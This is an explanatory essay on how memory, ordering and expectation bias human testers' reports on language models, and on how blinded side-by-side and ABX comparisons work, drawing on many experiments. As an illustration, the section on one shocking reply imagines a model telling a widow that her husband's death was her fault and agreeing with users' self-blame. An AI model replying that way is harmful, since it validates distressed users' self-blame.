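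## How memorable replies and their order shape a judgement

A tester who has counted nothing during 30 conversations has to write the report from what comes to mind. Memory may lead several testers to make some of the same errors, and averaging their scores cancels only the errors they don't share.

### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when an example is easy to recall for some other reason.

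In one of their experiments, people listened to a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous people of the other. Afterwards, 86 people wrote down every name they could remember, on average 12.3 of the very famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 people only had to say whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

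The true difference was a single name, so the experiment shows that fame can change a close judgement, but not that it would hide a large difference. Later experiments with Canadian students also found the bias, but it was 0.78 standard deviations in one, which is fairly large, and only 0.14 in another.

In a better-known experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. Most people chose the first position for most of the letters, although all five are more common in the third. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that a 2016 project with about 2,900 people found the same error, with an effect of half a standard deviation.

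However, the letter experiment has a weakness in that every question had the same correct answer, as with the 500 prime numbers. By the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and they chose their five from those eight. Someone who answered "first" for every consonant in the alphabet would usually have been right. The experiment with names is better evidence because the famous names belonged to women in half the lists and to men in the other half.

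Psychologists also disagree about whether ease of recall matters in itself, or only the number of examples that people recall. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), an article on Replication Index, a blog critical of much psychological research, argues that publication bias can explain 200 significant results on the effect of ease. The dispute matters little for testers, because a startling reply influences their judgement more than an ordinary one in either case.

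People can still judge frequency well despite the heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people who watch long series of simple events, such as coloured lights coming on, are generally quite accurate about how often each occurs. A tester who reports that a model uses bullet points in most of its replies is therefore probably right. An estimate of how often the model does something rare and shocking is more doubtful.

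People can also remember patterns that were never there. In experiments by the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman, participants looked at patients' drawings alongside descriptions of their symptoms. The participants greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, because suspicion and eyes seem to belong together. They made this error even when suspicious patients had drawn such eyes less often than other patients. A tester who reports that a model "gets preachy whenever religion comes up" may be making the same mistake, and could check by comparing how often the model preaches in conversations about religion and in conversations about other subjects.

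### One shocking reply in 30 conversations

Suppose a tester holds 30 conversations, and 29 are fine, but in the other the model tells a widow that her husband's death was her fault. The exact 95% interval for the rate of such replies is 0.1% to 17%, so the model might do this to as few as one user in a thousand or as many as one in six. The tester's horror doesn't narrow that range, but the reply will probably fill most of the report, and colleagues who read it may well assume a rate near the top.

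Sharing examples makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 testers each hold 30 conversations with a model that misbehaves in this way in 0.1% of conversations. Together they will see about 30 examples in 30,000 conversations. About 970 testers will see none and have nothing to post. Nearly all the others will see one in their 30 conversations, so an honest estimate from their own experience would be 3.3%, or 33 times the true rate.

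The 30 independent reports of the same appalling behaviour are a poor guide to its rate, though they seem like overwhelming confirmation to anyone who reads only those messages. If the true rate were 1%, about 260 of the 1,000 testers would see the behaviour at least once, and 30 reports would result if one in nine of them reported it. To interpret the reports, a company needs to know how many conversations people held and how many of those who saw the behaviour reported it.

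Selection can also make a model look better than it is. People share a dazzling poem more readily than an adequate one, so 30 such poems from 30,000 conversations are a poor guide to what users will get.

### Peaks and endings

Testers also judge how good a model is overall, which is more like summing up an experience than estimating a frequency. In 1993, Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman had people watch short plotless films, some pleasant and some unpleasant, and move a slider to show how they felt. The strongest feeling and the final feeling best predicted how people rated the film afterwards, according to *From Experience to Memory* (Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues, 2019). This became known as the peak-end rule.

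Suppose a tester would give 29 conversations 8 out of 10 and one bad conversation 1 out of 10, for an average of 7.8. A tester who followed the peak-end rule exactly, averaging only the most extreme conversation and the last, would give the model 4.5. If the bad conversation also came last, the score would be 1.

Probably nobody judges an experience by its peak and end alone. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from earlier research and found a correlation of 0.58 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.66) between the peak and end of an experience and people's later judgement of it. That is strong, but the average of the whole experience predicted the judgement about equally well. An experience with a very bad moment also tends to have a bad average, so the high correlation doesn't show that people forget the rest. The length of the experience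 made practically no difference to the judgement.

Strijbosch and colleagues suspected that the peak-end rule worked best for simple experiences, such as pain. They showed 40 students a virtual reality film of about 14 minutes, which began happily and ended in murder. The students rated their feelings for each part, and rated the film as a whole both immediately and a week later. Averages over the whole film predicted the overall ratings better than the peak and end did. A study of 40 people and one film is only modest evidence against the rule, but other research also counts against it. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in three national samples in which people's judgement of a whole day followed its average and depended little on how it ended. It also cites evidence that peaks and ends lose their influence somewhere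 between three and seven weeks after the event.

Testing a model is usually calm, varied work, so it probably resembles an ordinary day more than a painful medical procedure. But it also takes concentration, and *Mental effort and discomfort* found that the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict how people remembered a demanding mental task. The most reasonable guess is that one startling reply counts for more than a thirtieth of a tester's judgement of 30 conversations, but the other 29 conversations still matter a good deal.

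### Early mistakes and late ones

The order in which testers see good and bad replies could also matter. The best-known experiment is by Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*. They recruited 116 people, some with at least a year of university courses in entomology and some who knew little about insects, and analysed results from 111. Each person reviewed 40 pictures of insects and similar creatures, with labels that supposedly came from an AI system. Half the participants saw the 19 correct labels first, and the other half saw the 21 wrong ones first. After every five pictures, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

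Whether people saw the system's right or wrong labels first made no significant difference to novices, who overestimated its accuracy either way, probably because they couldn't recognize its mistakes. It made a large difference to people with training. Those who saw the right labels first reported higher trust on average, and 21 of the 28 said their trust fell as the mistakes appeared. Only eight of the 27 who saw the wrong labels first said their trust rose. One noticed the improvement but had already given up on the system because its mistakes "were too scandalous".

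Average trust is weak evidence of bias, though. Someone with a perfect memory who reported the share of correct labels so far, every five pictures, would give an average of about 80% in one order and 17% in the other. A fairer test is the estimate of the system's accuracy that everyone gave at the end, after seeing the same 40 pictures. Among trained participants, those who had seen the correct labels first still gave significantly higher estimates. The published statistics imply that the combination of order and training accounted for about 11% of the variation in the errors of these estimates that other factors didn't explain. But on a longer questionnaire about trust, also given at the end, the effect of order was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

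The result for trained participants is the one relevant to expert testers, who can recognize a bad reply. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) report in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* that two later experiments support it. In a 2021 experiment by Nourani and others, people who first saw a video recognition system's strengths thought better of it, while those who first saw its weaknesses relied more on themselves. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) adds that the first group made significantly more errors because they trusted the system too much, and that the second group underestimated it. In a 2023 experiment by Kim, Yang and Zhang, early errors caused a lasting drop in people's reliance on an algorithm, while later errors reduced it only briefly.

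Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found something closer to the opposite. They asked 364 people to act as military operators or social media moderators and watch a system classify 14 images. The system made no mistakes for some participants and wrongly flagged one harmless image for the rest, either at the beginning, at the end or at random. Average trust on a five-point scale was about the same after an early mistake (3.11) as after a late one (3.01). But among participants who saw a late mistake, it was 2.72 when the mistake was severe and 3.35 when it was minor.

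Even this pattern is a bit fragile. It was significant only in the military setting, and when the researchers left out people who had seen no mistakes, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08). A difference between the two designs could also explain the conflict. A system that gets its first 21 answers wrong gives people far more reason to distrust it than one that makes a single mistake and then gets 13 images right. A bad first impression may therefore fade after one failure but last after a long run of them, though neither experiment tested this directly.

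All these systems gave answers that were either right or wrong, whereas much of what testers report about a language model is a matter of degree. No published experiment seems to have repeated the comparison of early and late errors with a language model. The closest studies ask other questions:

- In four experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people relied heavily on language models from the start, with reliance at 83% on the first trial of one experiment. They became less reliant only when they were told the correct answers. A bad first reply can't make a bad first impression on someone who doesn't know it is bad.
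- *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people used a generative AI tool less after seeing more errors.
- In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of people who described their experience of made-up answers said that their trust hadn't changed, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. A few in the last group had not known about the problem and probably lost trust during the survey itself, after it showed them one example.

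### When one reply deserves its weight

A tester who lets one reply dominate a report may be right to do so. One participant in the experiment by Freel and colleagues said of the classifier, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." That is a sensible reason for distrust, because a company should care about roughly the rate of a failure multiplied by the harm it does. A failure a thousand times rarer than another can matter just as much if it is a thousand times worse. A trust rating combines rate and harm, so lower trust after a severe mistake is not proof of bias.

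A single reply is good evidence of severity, because colleagues can read what the model told the widow and judge how much harm it would do. It also gives some evidence of frequency, though poor. Suppose the company has decided that any rate above one in 100,000 is unacceptable. At that rate, a tester with 30 conversations would have only a 0.03% chance of seeing the behaviour, so one sighting by one tester is a strong reason to delay the release. The inference is much weaker if that tester is one of 1,000 who each had 30 conversations, because the chance that at least one of them would see the behaviour is then about 26%.

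A strange reply can also reveal a general tendency. Perhaps the model blamed the widow because it accepted her hint that she was responsible, and it would agree with any user who suggested something terrible about themselves. Testing this is more useful than describing the first reply at greater length. The tester can send the same message 20 times, then send 20 different messages in which people blame themselves for something. If the model agrees with half of them, it often responds this way to self-blame, even though such messages are uncommon. If the failure never happens again, it is probably rarer or depends on some detail of the original conversation.

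A report can separate how bad a reply was from how often such replies occurred by describing the worst reply, how many conversations contained anything like it, and how many conversations there were in all. "One reply in 30 conversations blamed a bereaved user, and I couldn't reproduce it in 20 attempts" is still alarming, but it doesn't suggest the model does this all the time.

### Keeping a log and mixing the order

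The simplest fix is to save every conversation, including the dull ones. In the example with 1,000 testers, a full log would show 30 failures in 30,000 conversations, which gives the correct rate of 0.1%. A log of only the interesting conversations would contain the 30 failures and very little to compare them with. A colleague can also read the full log later in a different order, without having formed the tester's first impression. There seems to be no published trial of whether logging improves testers' reports, so the main support for it is the calculation above.

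Testers can also score each conversation before starting the next, while they still remember the ordinary ones. This helps only if the company uses the scores. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that in Fredrickson and Kahneman's film experiment, people who rated their feelings throughout gave much the same overall judgements as people who didn't. In the insect experiment, participants rated their confidence in each of the 40 labels, and order still affected the trained participants' final estimates of accuracy. The company should therefore calculate the average or count from the individual scores and record the tester's closing impression as separate evidence. It should also record severe failures in their own column, because an average of 7.8 out of ten would hide the reply to the widow.

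Scores given immediately can still depend on the previous reply. A mediocre reply may seem good after a dreadful one. Tversky and Kahneman dealt with a similar problem in an experiment on memory for word pairs by putting the same filler pairs at the beginning and end of the recording. A tester could likewise open and close each session with a few routine prompts that don't count towards the result.

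When testers compare two models, the company should vary which one they try first. Suppose people score the first model they try half a point too high. If all six testers start with the old version, the new one will seem half a point worse than it is. If three start with each, the error cancels in the average. Tossing a coin for each tester is riskier with so few people, because at least five of the six would start with the same version more than a fifth of the time. It is better to randomly assign three testers to start with each version. This won't remove every effect of order, since trying an awful old version first might raise the new one's score more than trying a good new version first lowers the old one's.

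Order may not always matter much. *A Graph-to-Text Approach to Knowledge-Grounded Response Generation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a small study in which people talked to a robot running different language models. A model's average scores for factual accuracy and conversation differed by at most 0.4 points between people who used it first and people who used it last, and the researchers concluded that order had minimal impact. But their estimates were too uncertain to rule out an effect of nearly a point, so changing the order may still be worthwhile, since it takes a company almost no effort.

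## How expectations change what testers report

An expectation effect is a shift in judgement caused by what a person has heard or believed beforehand. A tester who tries two versions of a model in random order usually still knows which one is new. If the tester believes the new one is better, that belief may affect every conversation, so saving a full log or holding more conversations won't remove the error. Researchers measure expectation effects by giving people different descriptions of the same system.

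### One set of models, three kinds of description

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) varied what people were told about a language model before they used it. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Beforehand, each saw a page introducing a model, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described either the model the person was about to use or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

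The design is crossed, which means that the researchers paired every model in a family with every description. Nine people had each pairing.

| Model used | Described as the weakest | Described as the middle one | Described as the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Matched | Oversold | Oversold |
| Middle | Undersold | Matched | Oversold |
| Strongest | Undersold | Undersold | Matched |

This makes it possible to separate the description's effect from the model's. But the groups did not have equally good models, because nobody can undersell the weakest model or oversell the strongest. Each group had 54 people. In the Oversold group, 36 used the weakest model in its family, and in the Undersold group, 36 used the strongest.

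Everyone worked with their model on three tasks, for at least five minutes each. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of initials. They rated the model on two scales before and after the tasks. The first, from 1 to 5, averaged their agreement with statements about how useful and easy to use the model was. The second, from 1 to 7, measured how intelligent the model seemed, based on where they placed it between pairs of opposites such as "foolish" and "sensible".

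Before the tasks, the Oversold group gave an average rating of 4.21 for usefulness and the Undersold group 3.96. For intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79. Cohen's d, the gap divided by the standard deviation, was 0.43 for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the Oversold group would give a higher rating than a random member of the Undersold group about 62% of the time for usefulness and 68% for intelligence. Most of the gap in intelligence ratings came from underselling, since the Matched group's average of 5.33 was close to the Oversold group's.

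The paper's description of the procedure puts the first questionnaires before the page, which would mean the page couldn't have caused these gaps. This is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper treats the ratings as coming after the page, and because chance alone would produce a gap this large in the intelligence ratings less than once in 1,000 experiments.

### How much of the gap survives use

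After the tasks, the Oversold group lowered their ratings, the Undersold group raised theirs, and the Matched group's ratings fell slightly. Morabito and colleagues say the gap between the Oversold and Undersold groups did not fully close. For anyone who relies on testers, the size of the remaining gap is the most important number in the experiment, and the paper doesn't give it. It reports how much each group's ratings changed, but not the average ratings after use or a test of the difference between them.

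The researchers showed that, among people using the same model, a more flattering description led to a larger fall in ratings. But this would happen even if the description had no lasting effect. Suppose one person reads a flattering description and expects a 6 for intelligence, another reads a less flattering one and expects a 4, and both rate the same model 5 after using it. The first person's rating has fallen and the second's has risen, even though the descriptions made no difference to the final ratings. To find out how much of the effect lasts, the researchers would need to compare the final ratings of people who used the same model under different descriptions.

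The paper also warns companies that overselling a model may lower satisfaction later, but falling ratings don't show this either. A rating that falls from 6 to 5.2 is still higher than one that rises from 4 to 4.8. If the gap does persist, the people who heard the exaggerated description still rate the model more favourably.

### Whether impressions follow the quality of the work

GPT-5 scored each finished piece of work from 1 to 5. Stronger models led to better work, but describing a model as weak or strong made no significant difference (p = 0.28).

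Morabito and colleagues then looked for what predicted the change in each person's impressions. The figures below show how many standard deviations the change in impression rose for each one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
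| Gain in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality was statistically significant, but all the others were. The researchers conclude that users rate "the pitch, not the product". That conclusion is too strong, because two of the predictors overlap with what they are meant to predict. People whose opinion of a model has risen will naturally say that it exceeded their expectations. The researchers reply that the questions used different scales and came at different times, but the questions still asked about nearly the same thing. The confidence questions asked people whether they could succeed at a task with the chatbot, so their answers partly reflect their opinion of it.

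Quality, on the other hand, had little chance of predicting how impressions changed. Someone who expected the best model and got excellent work from it had no reason to revise a high rating. The quality scores, which came from GPT-5, were also noisy. Three human raters scored a sample of the work, and their scores had an average correlation of only 0.30 with one another. GPT-5's scores also had a correlation of 0.30 with the raters' average. After the usual correction for noise in the raters' scores, GPT-5's scores would have a correlation of about 0.4 with the quality that the raters' scores reflected in common. A true correlation of 0.5 between quality and changes in impressions would therefore appear as about 0.2 when measured with GPT-5's scores. The results rule out a true correlation of 0.5 for usefulness but not for intelligence, where the 95% interval reaches about 0.26.

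The researchers didn't correct any of the paper's p-values for the number of tests. For the six comparisons between pairs of groups before use, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.008. The gap in intelligence ratings easily meets that threshold (p = 0.0009), but the gap in usefulness ratings doesn't (p = 0.029). The researchers defend their results by pointing out that the effects appeared on both scales. This is weaker evidence than two separate experiments would give, because the same people filled in both scales, and a group that happened to include more optimists would score higher on each.

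Expectations may also affect the conversations themselves. On the task with initials, people in the Oversold group sent more and shorter messages, mostly orders such as "try again". People in the Undersold group wrote longer messages that built on the model's suggestions. This difference may come from the models rather than people's beliefs, because the Oversold group mostly had weaker models and so had more reason to ask again. The task also always came last, so the researchers can't tell whether the effect was largest there because the task was open-ended or because the effect had built up over the session.

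Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* describes other research in which the same chatbot responded differently depending on what users assumed about AI. If testers' expectations also change a model's responses, having a colleague read the log without knowing which version produced it won't remove the influence of those expectations.

### From crowd workers to expert testers

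The participants were members of the public, and most had probably never tested a model before its release. Morabito and colleagues checked whether the description affected people less if they used chatbots often or felt comfortable with AI. They found no significant difference in any of eight tests, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a moderate one. Using a chatbot every day is also very different from knowing the Model Spec almost by heart, and the researchers didn't ask what participants already thought of the particular models.

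Experience could make testers harder to mislead in some ways and easier in others. Someone who had worked with GPT-5 for months would soon notice that the model on the screen was really GPT-3.5. But release reviews compare neighbouring versions, which are much harder to tell apart, so testers see less evidence in the conversations that could correct a false belief. Experienced testers may also have firmer expectations, because they know what the training was supposed to improve.

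For the best-known public leaderboards, the experiment doesn't support the paper's claim that leaderboard preference data measure expectations at least as much as the models. Those leaderboards collect votes before revealing the models' names, whereas everyone in the experiment thought they knew which model they were using.

### Where other experiments agree and clash

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) let 365 people in Britain choose between two models, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Both were GPT-4o mini, so they did not differ in actual performance. Some participants also saw an energy label, which gave the five-star model an F and the three-star model a B. Of those who saw the label, 39% chose the three-star model, compared with 5% of those who did not.

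Among the 173 people who saw the label, those who chose three stars were less satisfied and thought the quality was lower than those who chose five. A randomly chosen five-star user was more satisfied than a randomly chosen three-star user about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. Morabito and colleagues don't report this gap after use, but it's about as large as the gap in usefulness they found before use. However, Klesel and Messer let people choose their model, and someone who gives up two stars to save energy may already be harder to impress with AI. Randomly assigning the stars would have ruled out that explanation.

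*From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 1,260 participants in total, that used statements to raise or lower expectations of advice. People with higher expectations rated suggestions of the same quality more favourably. Both this result and Klesel and Messer's suggest that ratings move towards what people expect. Disappointment could in principle have made people with high expectations harsher instead.

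An experiment with a computer mouse seems to contradict them. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, asked 28 students to click on targets with the same ordinary mouse under three descriptions. The students were told once that it was a plain mouse, once that AI was correcting their movements, and once that AI was also using a sensor on their hand. They expected to do much better with AI, giving average ratings of about 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the plain mouse. But they clicked no faster or more accurately, and their ratings of workload, usability and their own performance showed no reliable improvement. The mouse with the supposed sensor scored about ten points below the plain one on the 0-to-100 usability scale, though this difference was not significant in the more suitable test.

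In the interviews afterwards, by contrast, most students said they had noticed some AI support, and described the mouse with the supposed movement correction as "smoother" or "faster". Nobody suspected a trick, although several wondered whether practice explained the improvement. These answers may be the experiment's most worrying result for release testing, because a tester's report is closer to an interview than to a standard questionnaire. But they are rather weak evidence, because the interviewers asked people about a feature they believed was real, and the researchers did not count how often people described the plain mouse in similar terms.

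Earlier experiments with sham AI also found different effects on performance. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), some people solving word puzzles believed that an AI system was watching them through their webcam and adjusting the difficulty. They rated their performance more highly than people without the supposed help, but made no fewer errors. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people with a sham AI system performed better and responded faster, even after the researchers had told them to expect it to work badly. According to von Felten and colleagues, that warning did not lower people's expectations, so the result is weak evidence of how people perform when they expect a bad system.

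The conflict probably arises partly because people can check quality more easily in some tasks than in others. Someone clicking on a target can see whether they hit it. Literary style is harder to check, which leaves far more room for a label to matter, as Haverals and Martin (2026) found in *The Human-Authorship Halo*. They gave 556 people pairs of short passages and asked which better matched a given style, such as a dream or a sonnet. In each pair, one passage came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, and GPT-4 wrote the other.

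| Labels on the passages | Share choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

The labels moved choices by six to eight percentage points in either direction. Each person saw only one kind of labelling, so they couldn't notice the swap. But the label for the human passage also named Queneau, so people may have favoured a famous author rather than human writers in general. The researchers repeated the experiment with neutral labels and got the same pattern, but only with language models as judges.

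The word "AI" raised expectations in the mouse experiment and lowered preferences in the literary one. So a label's effect depends on what people believe about the thing it names. A tester may judge a new version too generously if they think each version improves on the last, or too harshly if they remember a disastrous release.

### What testers know during a release review

Testers usually know much more about a model than its name. Only some of that knowledge resembles what researchers have varied in experiments.

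The best evidence concerns claims about capability. If colleagues say that a new version is much better at reasoning, testers will probably start with a higher opinion of it, as members of the public did. That this opinion would last through several days of expert testing is only an inference, because Morabito and colleagues studied single sessions and Klesel and Messer's participants took about ten minutes on average.

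There is less evidence about the effect of newness. The page in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues showed a release year, but always alongside the model's name and scores, so the year's own effect is unknown. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested the words "new" and "old" separately and found that language models acting as judges favoured answers labelled as new. It's reasonable to suspect that people do the same, especially people who have just spent months building the new version, but the experiment didn't test people.

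Beliefs about who built the model can have a similar effect. *Label Effects* (2026) used eye-tracking to show that when people judge how far to trust something, they rely heavily on labels that show whether a human or an AI produced it. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested labels naming particular models, with language models as the judges. Text by Claude scored 60% under its own name but only about 18% when the researchers labelled it as Gemini's. A company's testers also have a job, colleagues and often shares at stake, and none of these experiments gave anyone a comparable reason to prefer one model. Loyalty might make testers lenient, though they may also take pride in finding faults because that is their job.

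None of these experiments involved a release date. A tester who knows that the launch is close may understate a fault or decide it is too small to mention. This worry is plausible, and it resembles METR's concern that Anthropic's staff might feel pressure to give reassuring answers in a follow-up conversation. It differs from an expectation effect because the tester may see the fault and still not report it. Hiding which version is new would do little to help if the tester knows that any serious complaint will delay the launch.

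Even a modest expectation effect can be seriously misleading because it doesn't average out over many comparisons. Suppose two versions of a model are equally good, but knowing which is new makes a tester prefer it in 57% of pairs instead of 50%. That shift of seven percentage points is about the size of the one Haverals and Martin found. It would be hard to distinguish from chance after 20 pairs, but after 398 the tester would have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in favour of a version that is no better. Adding testers wouldn't remove the bias if they had all read the same internal announcement.

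A company can at least find out what its testers expect. Morabito and colleagues recommend a short questionnaire about expectations alongside any rating. Before the first conversation, each tester could write down how they expect the new version to differ from the old one and how confident they are. If five testers predict that it will be warmer and then all report that it is, the company should check this more carefully than a change nobody predicted. Five testers are too few for a precise statistical correction, though, and their prediction may have been right.

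Von Felten and colleagues recommend placebo controls as another way to separate real improvements from expectations. In a release review, a company could occasionally give testers the current version and tell them it is the new one. If six out of ten testers say it is better than the current version, and six out of ten later say the same about the real new version, their reports are no evidence of an improvement. The company would have to explain the deception afterwards, and it couldn't do this often because testers would learn to doubt what it tells them about later versions. But a few sessions would measure the expectation effect in the company's own testers, which experiments on crowd workers and students can't do.

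## How blinded side-by-side comparison works

In a blinded side-by-side comparison, testers read two models' replies to the same prompt and choose the better one without knowing which model wrote which. This keeps the models' names from influencing the choice. The procedure also controls the prompts, settings, presentation order and discussion among testers, each to address a different error.

### The procedure

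1. Fix the prompts. The company chooses the prompts, and how many to use, before anyone reads a reply. Testers then can't steer towards faults they expect or stop when the result suits them.
2. Generate fresh replies under equal settings. Both models get the same temperature and hidden instructions, with no stored notes about the user, and the company keeps the first reply to each prompt. This removes differences that come from the settings. It also stops anyone from comparing an average new reply with the best old one they remember.
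3. Strip the names. This removes the direct effect of the label, which shifted people's choices in the experiment by Haverals and Martin. Speed can also identify a model, so testers should see both replies complete and at the same moment. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a public ranking that adjusts for loading time.
4. Randomise left and right for each pair. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, kept by a public website where people vote between anonymous models, recorded in May 2026 that votes in one kind of comparison favoured the model on the left. With random placement, such a habit helps each model equally on average.
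5. Score before discussion. One tester's opinion then can't spread to the others, and averaging can cancel more of their errors.
6. Allow ties. Testers who have to choose between two equally good replies may fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer one, and the result will look like a preference.
7. Unblind last. Someone who isn't a tester keeps the key until all the scores are in and the company has decided which to exclude. Nobody can then discard scores because they favour the wrong model.

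Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, followed much of this procedure when it compared the personalities of two OpenAI models after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. It paid 490 evaluators, who held 850 conversations. Both models answered each prompt, labelled "Model A" and "Model B", and Surge AI randomised the labels for every conversation. Evaluators rated each model on qualities such as length, tone and sycophancy, gave written reasons, and then stated an overall preference. They could say that they were unsure or that one model was negligibly better, but they could not choose a plain tie.

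The evaluators wrote their own prompts, on subjects such as sensitive life advice, so Surge AI had less control over the range of prompts. But both models answered each prompt, so neither had easier questions.

### Preferring one model and telling two apart

In a preference test, testers pick the better reply, whereas a discrimination test measures whether they can tell the models apart at all. The best-known discrimination test, ABX, comes from audio. A listener hears recordings A and B, then X, a randomly chosen repeat of one of them, and says which one X was.

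Someone who guesses in all 16 rounds will be right in eight on average. Of the 65,536 equally likely sequences of right and wrong guesses, 2,517 have 12 or more right, so the chance of doing that well by guessing is 3.8%. A tester needs at least 12 right to pass at the usual 5% level, because the chance of guessing 11 or more right is 10.5%.

The test needs a change for language models, because if X were an exact copy of one of two replies, the tester could match the words. X should instead be a reply to a new prompt, and the tester should have several labelled replies from each model to learn from. Passing then shows that the tester has noticed something that recurs across a model's replies.

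ABX is a good way to check a claim that a new version is obviously different. A tester who can identify the version in 90% of trials will get at least 12 of 16 right in 98% of tests, so a lower score is strong evidence against the claim. It is much weaker evidence against a subtle difference, because a tester who is right in 70% of trials will get at least 12 right in only 45% of tests.

Testers may be able to tell two models apart without preferring either, perhaps because one puts spaces around its dashes. A reliable blinded preference does imply that the replies differ in some way testers notice, even if they can't describe it. A company deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know if testers prefer it and what faults it has. Their ability to tell the models apart matters to the company chiefly because a tester who recognises a model is no longer blinded.

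### How style gives the model away

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified which model wrote a new reply 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 88.9% when the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, and 73.1% when they replaced all the text with a placeholder and left only formatting such as headings, bold type and lists.

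Release reviews usually compare versions from one company, which are harder to tell apart than models from different companies. A classifier correctly identified which of four sizes of the same Qwen model had produced a response only 59.8% of the time, but that is still above the 25% expected from guessing and enough to partly undo the blinding.

The newest language models can recognise other models' writing without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models, without giving them a list of candidates. On texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon about 98% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol only 59% of the time. In their explanations,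 the three most accurate models mentioned curly quotation marks for GPT, spaced dashes for Claude, and stacked adjectives and clichés for Gemini.

They could rarely name the exact version. Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, but for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025. Desai and colleagues conclude that success depends on how long a model has been public. This isn't very reassuring for a company whose testers may have used the current version every day for months.

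There is less evidence about people, and most of it concerns telling AI text from human text. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), people judging haiku were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators working with texts in nine languages were right 87.6% of the time. A haiku gives a reader very little text to judge, which may explain much of the gap. Neither result shows how well an experienced tester can tell two versions of one model apart.

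Recognising the source of an answer doesn't necessarily change the score. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that people's ability to tell therapists' answers from models' did not significantly predict their ratings (p = 0.27). But the estimate was imprecise, and its 95% interval includes an effect that would nearly halve the odds of a higher rating.

A company can check its blinding by asking testers, after they score each pair, which reply they think came from the new version. But testers can guess right more than half the time without recognising either version. If they always guess that the reply they preferred is the new one, and the new version wins 60% of pairs on merit, they will be right 60% of the time. It is safer to have other people try an ABX test on replies from the same two versions.

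### What removing style also removes

One way to keep testers from recognizing the models is to make their replies look alike. VentureBeat reported in 2025 on a public website where people could compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o blind. The site's anonymous creator had told both models to give short replies without formatting, because otherwise "its too easy to see which one is which".

Such instructions probably make it harder for human readers to recognise a model, since they notice length and bullet points first, but a classifier can still identify it almost as often. Sun and colleagues found that limiting four small models' replies to one paragraph of at most 100 words lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. For the five chat models, accuracy was still 91.4% after another model paraphrased the replies. Summarising the replies lowered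 it to 58.1%, but a summary leaves out most of what a tester is supposed to judge.

Even with one-word answers, *Forty Questions* (2026) identified all ten models it tested under random code names (95% interval 69% to 100%). The method combined answers to more than 90 questions per model, so a tester reading one reply couldn't do the same. The result shows that a model can be recognisable from the content of its answers, even when they have no visible style.

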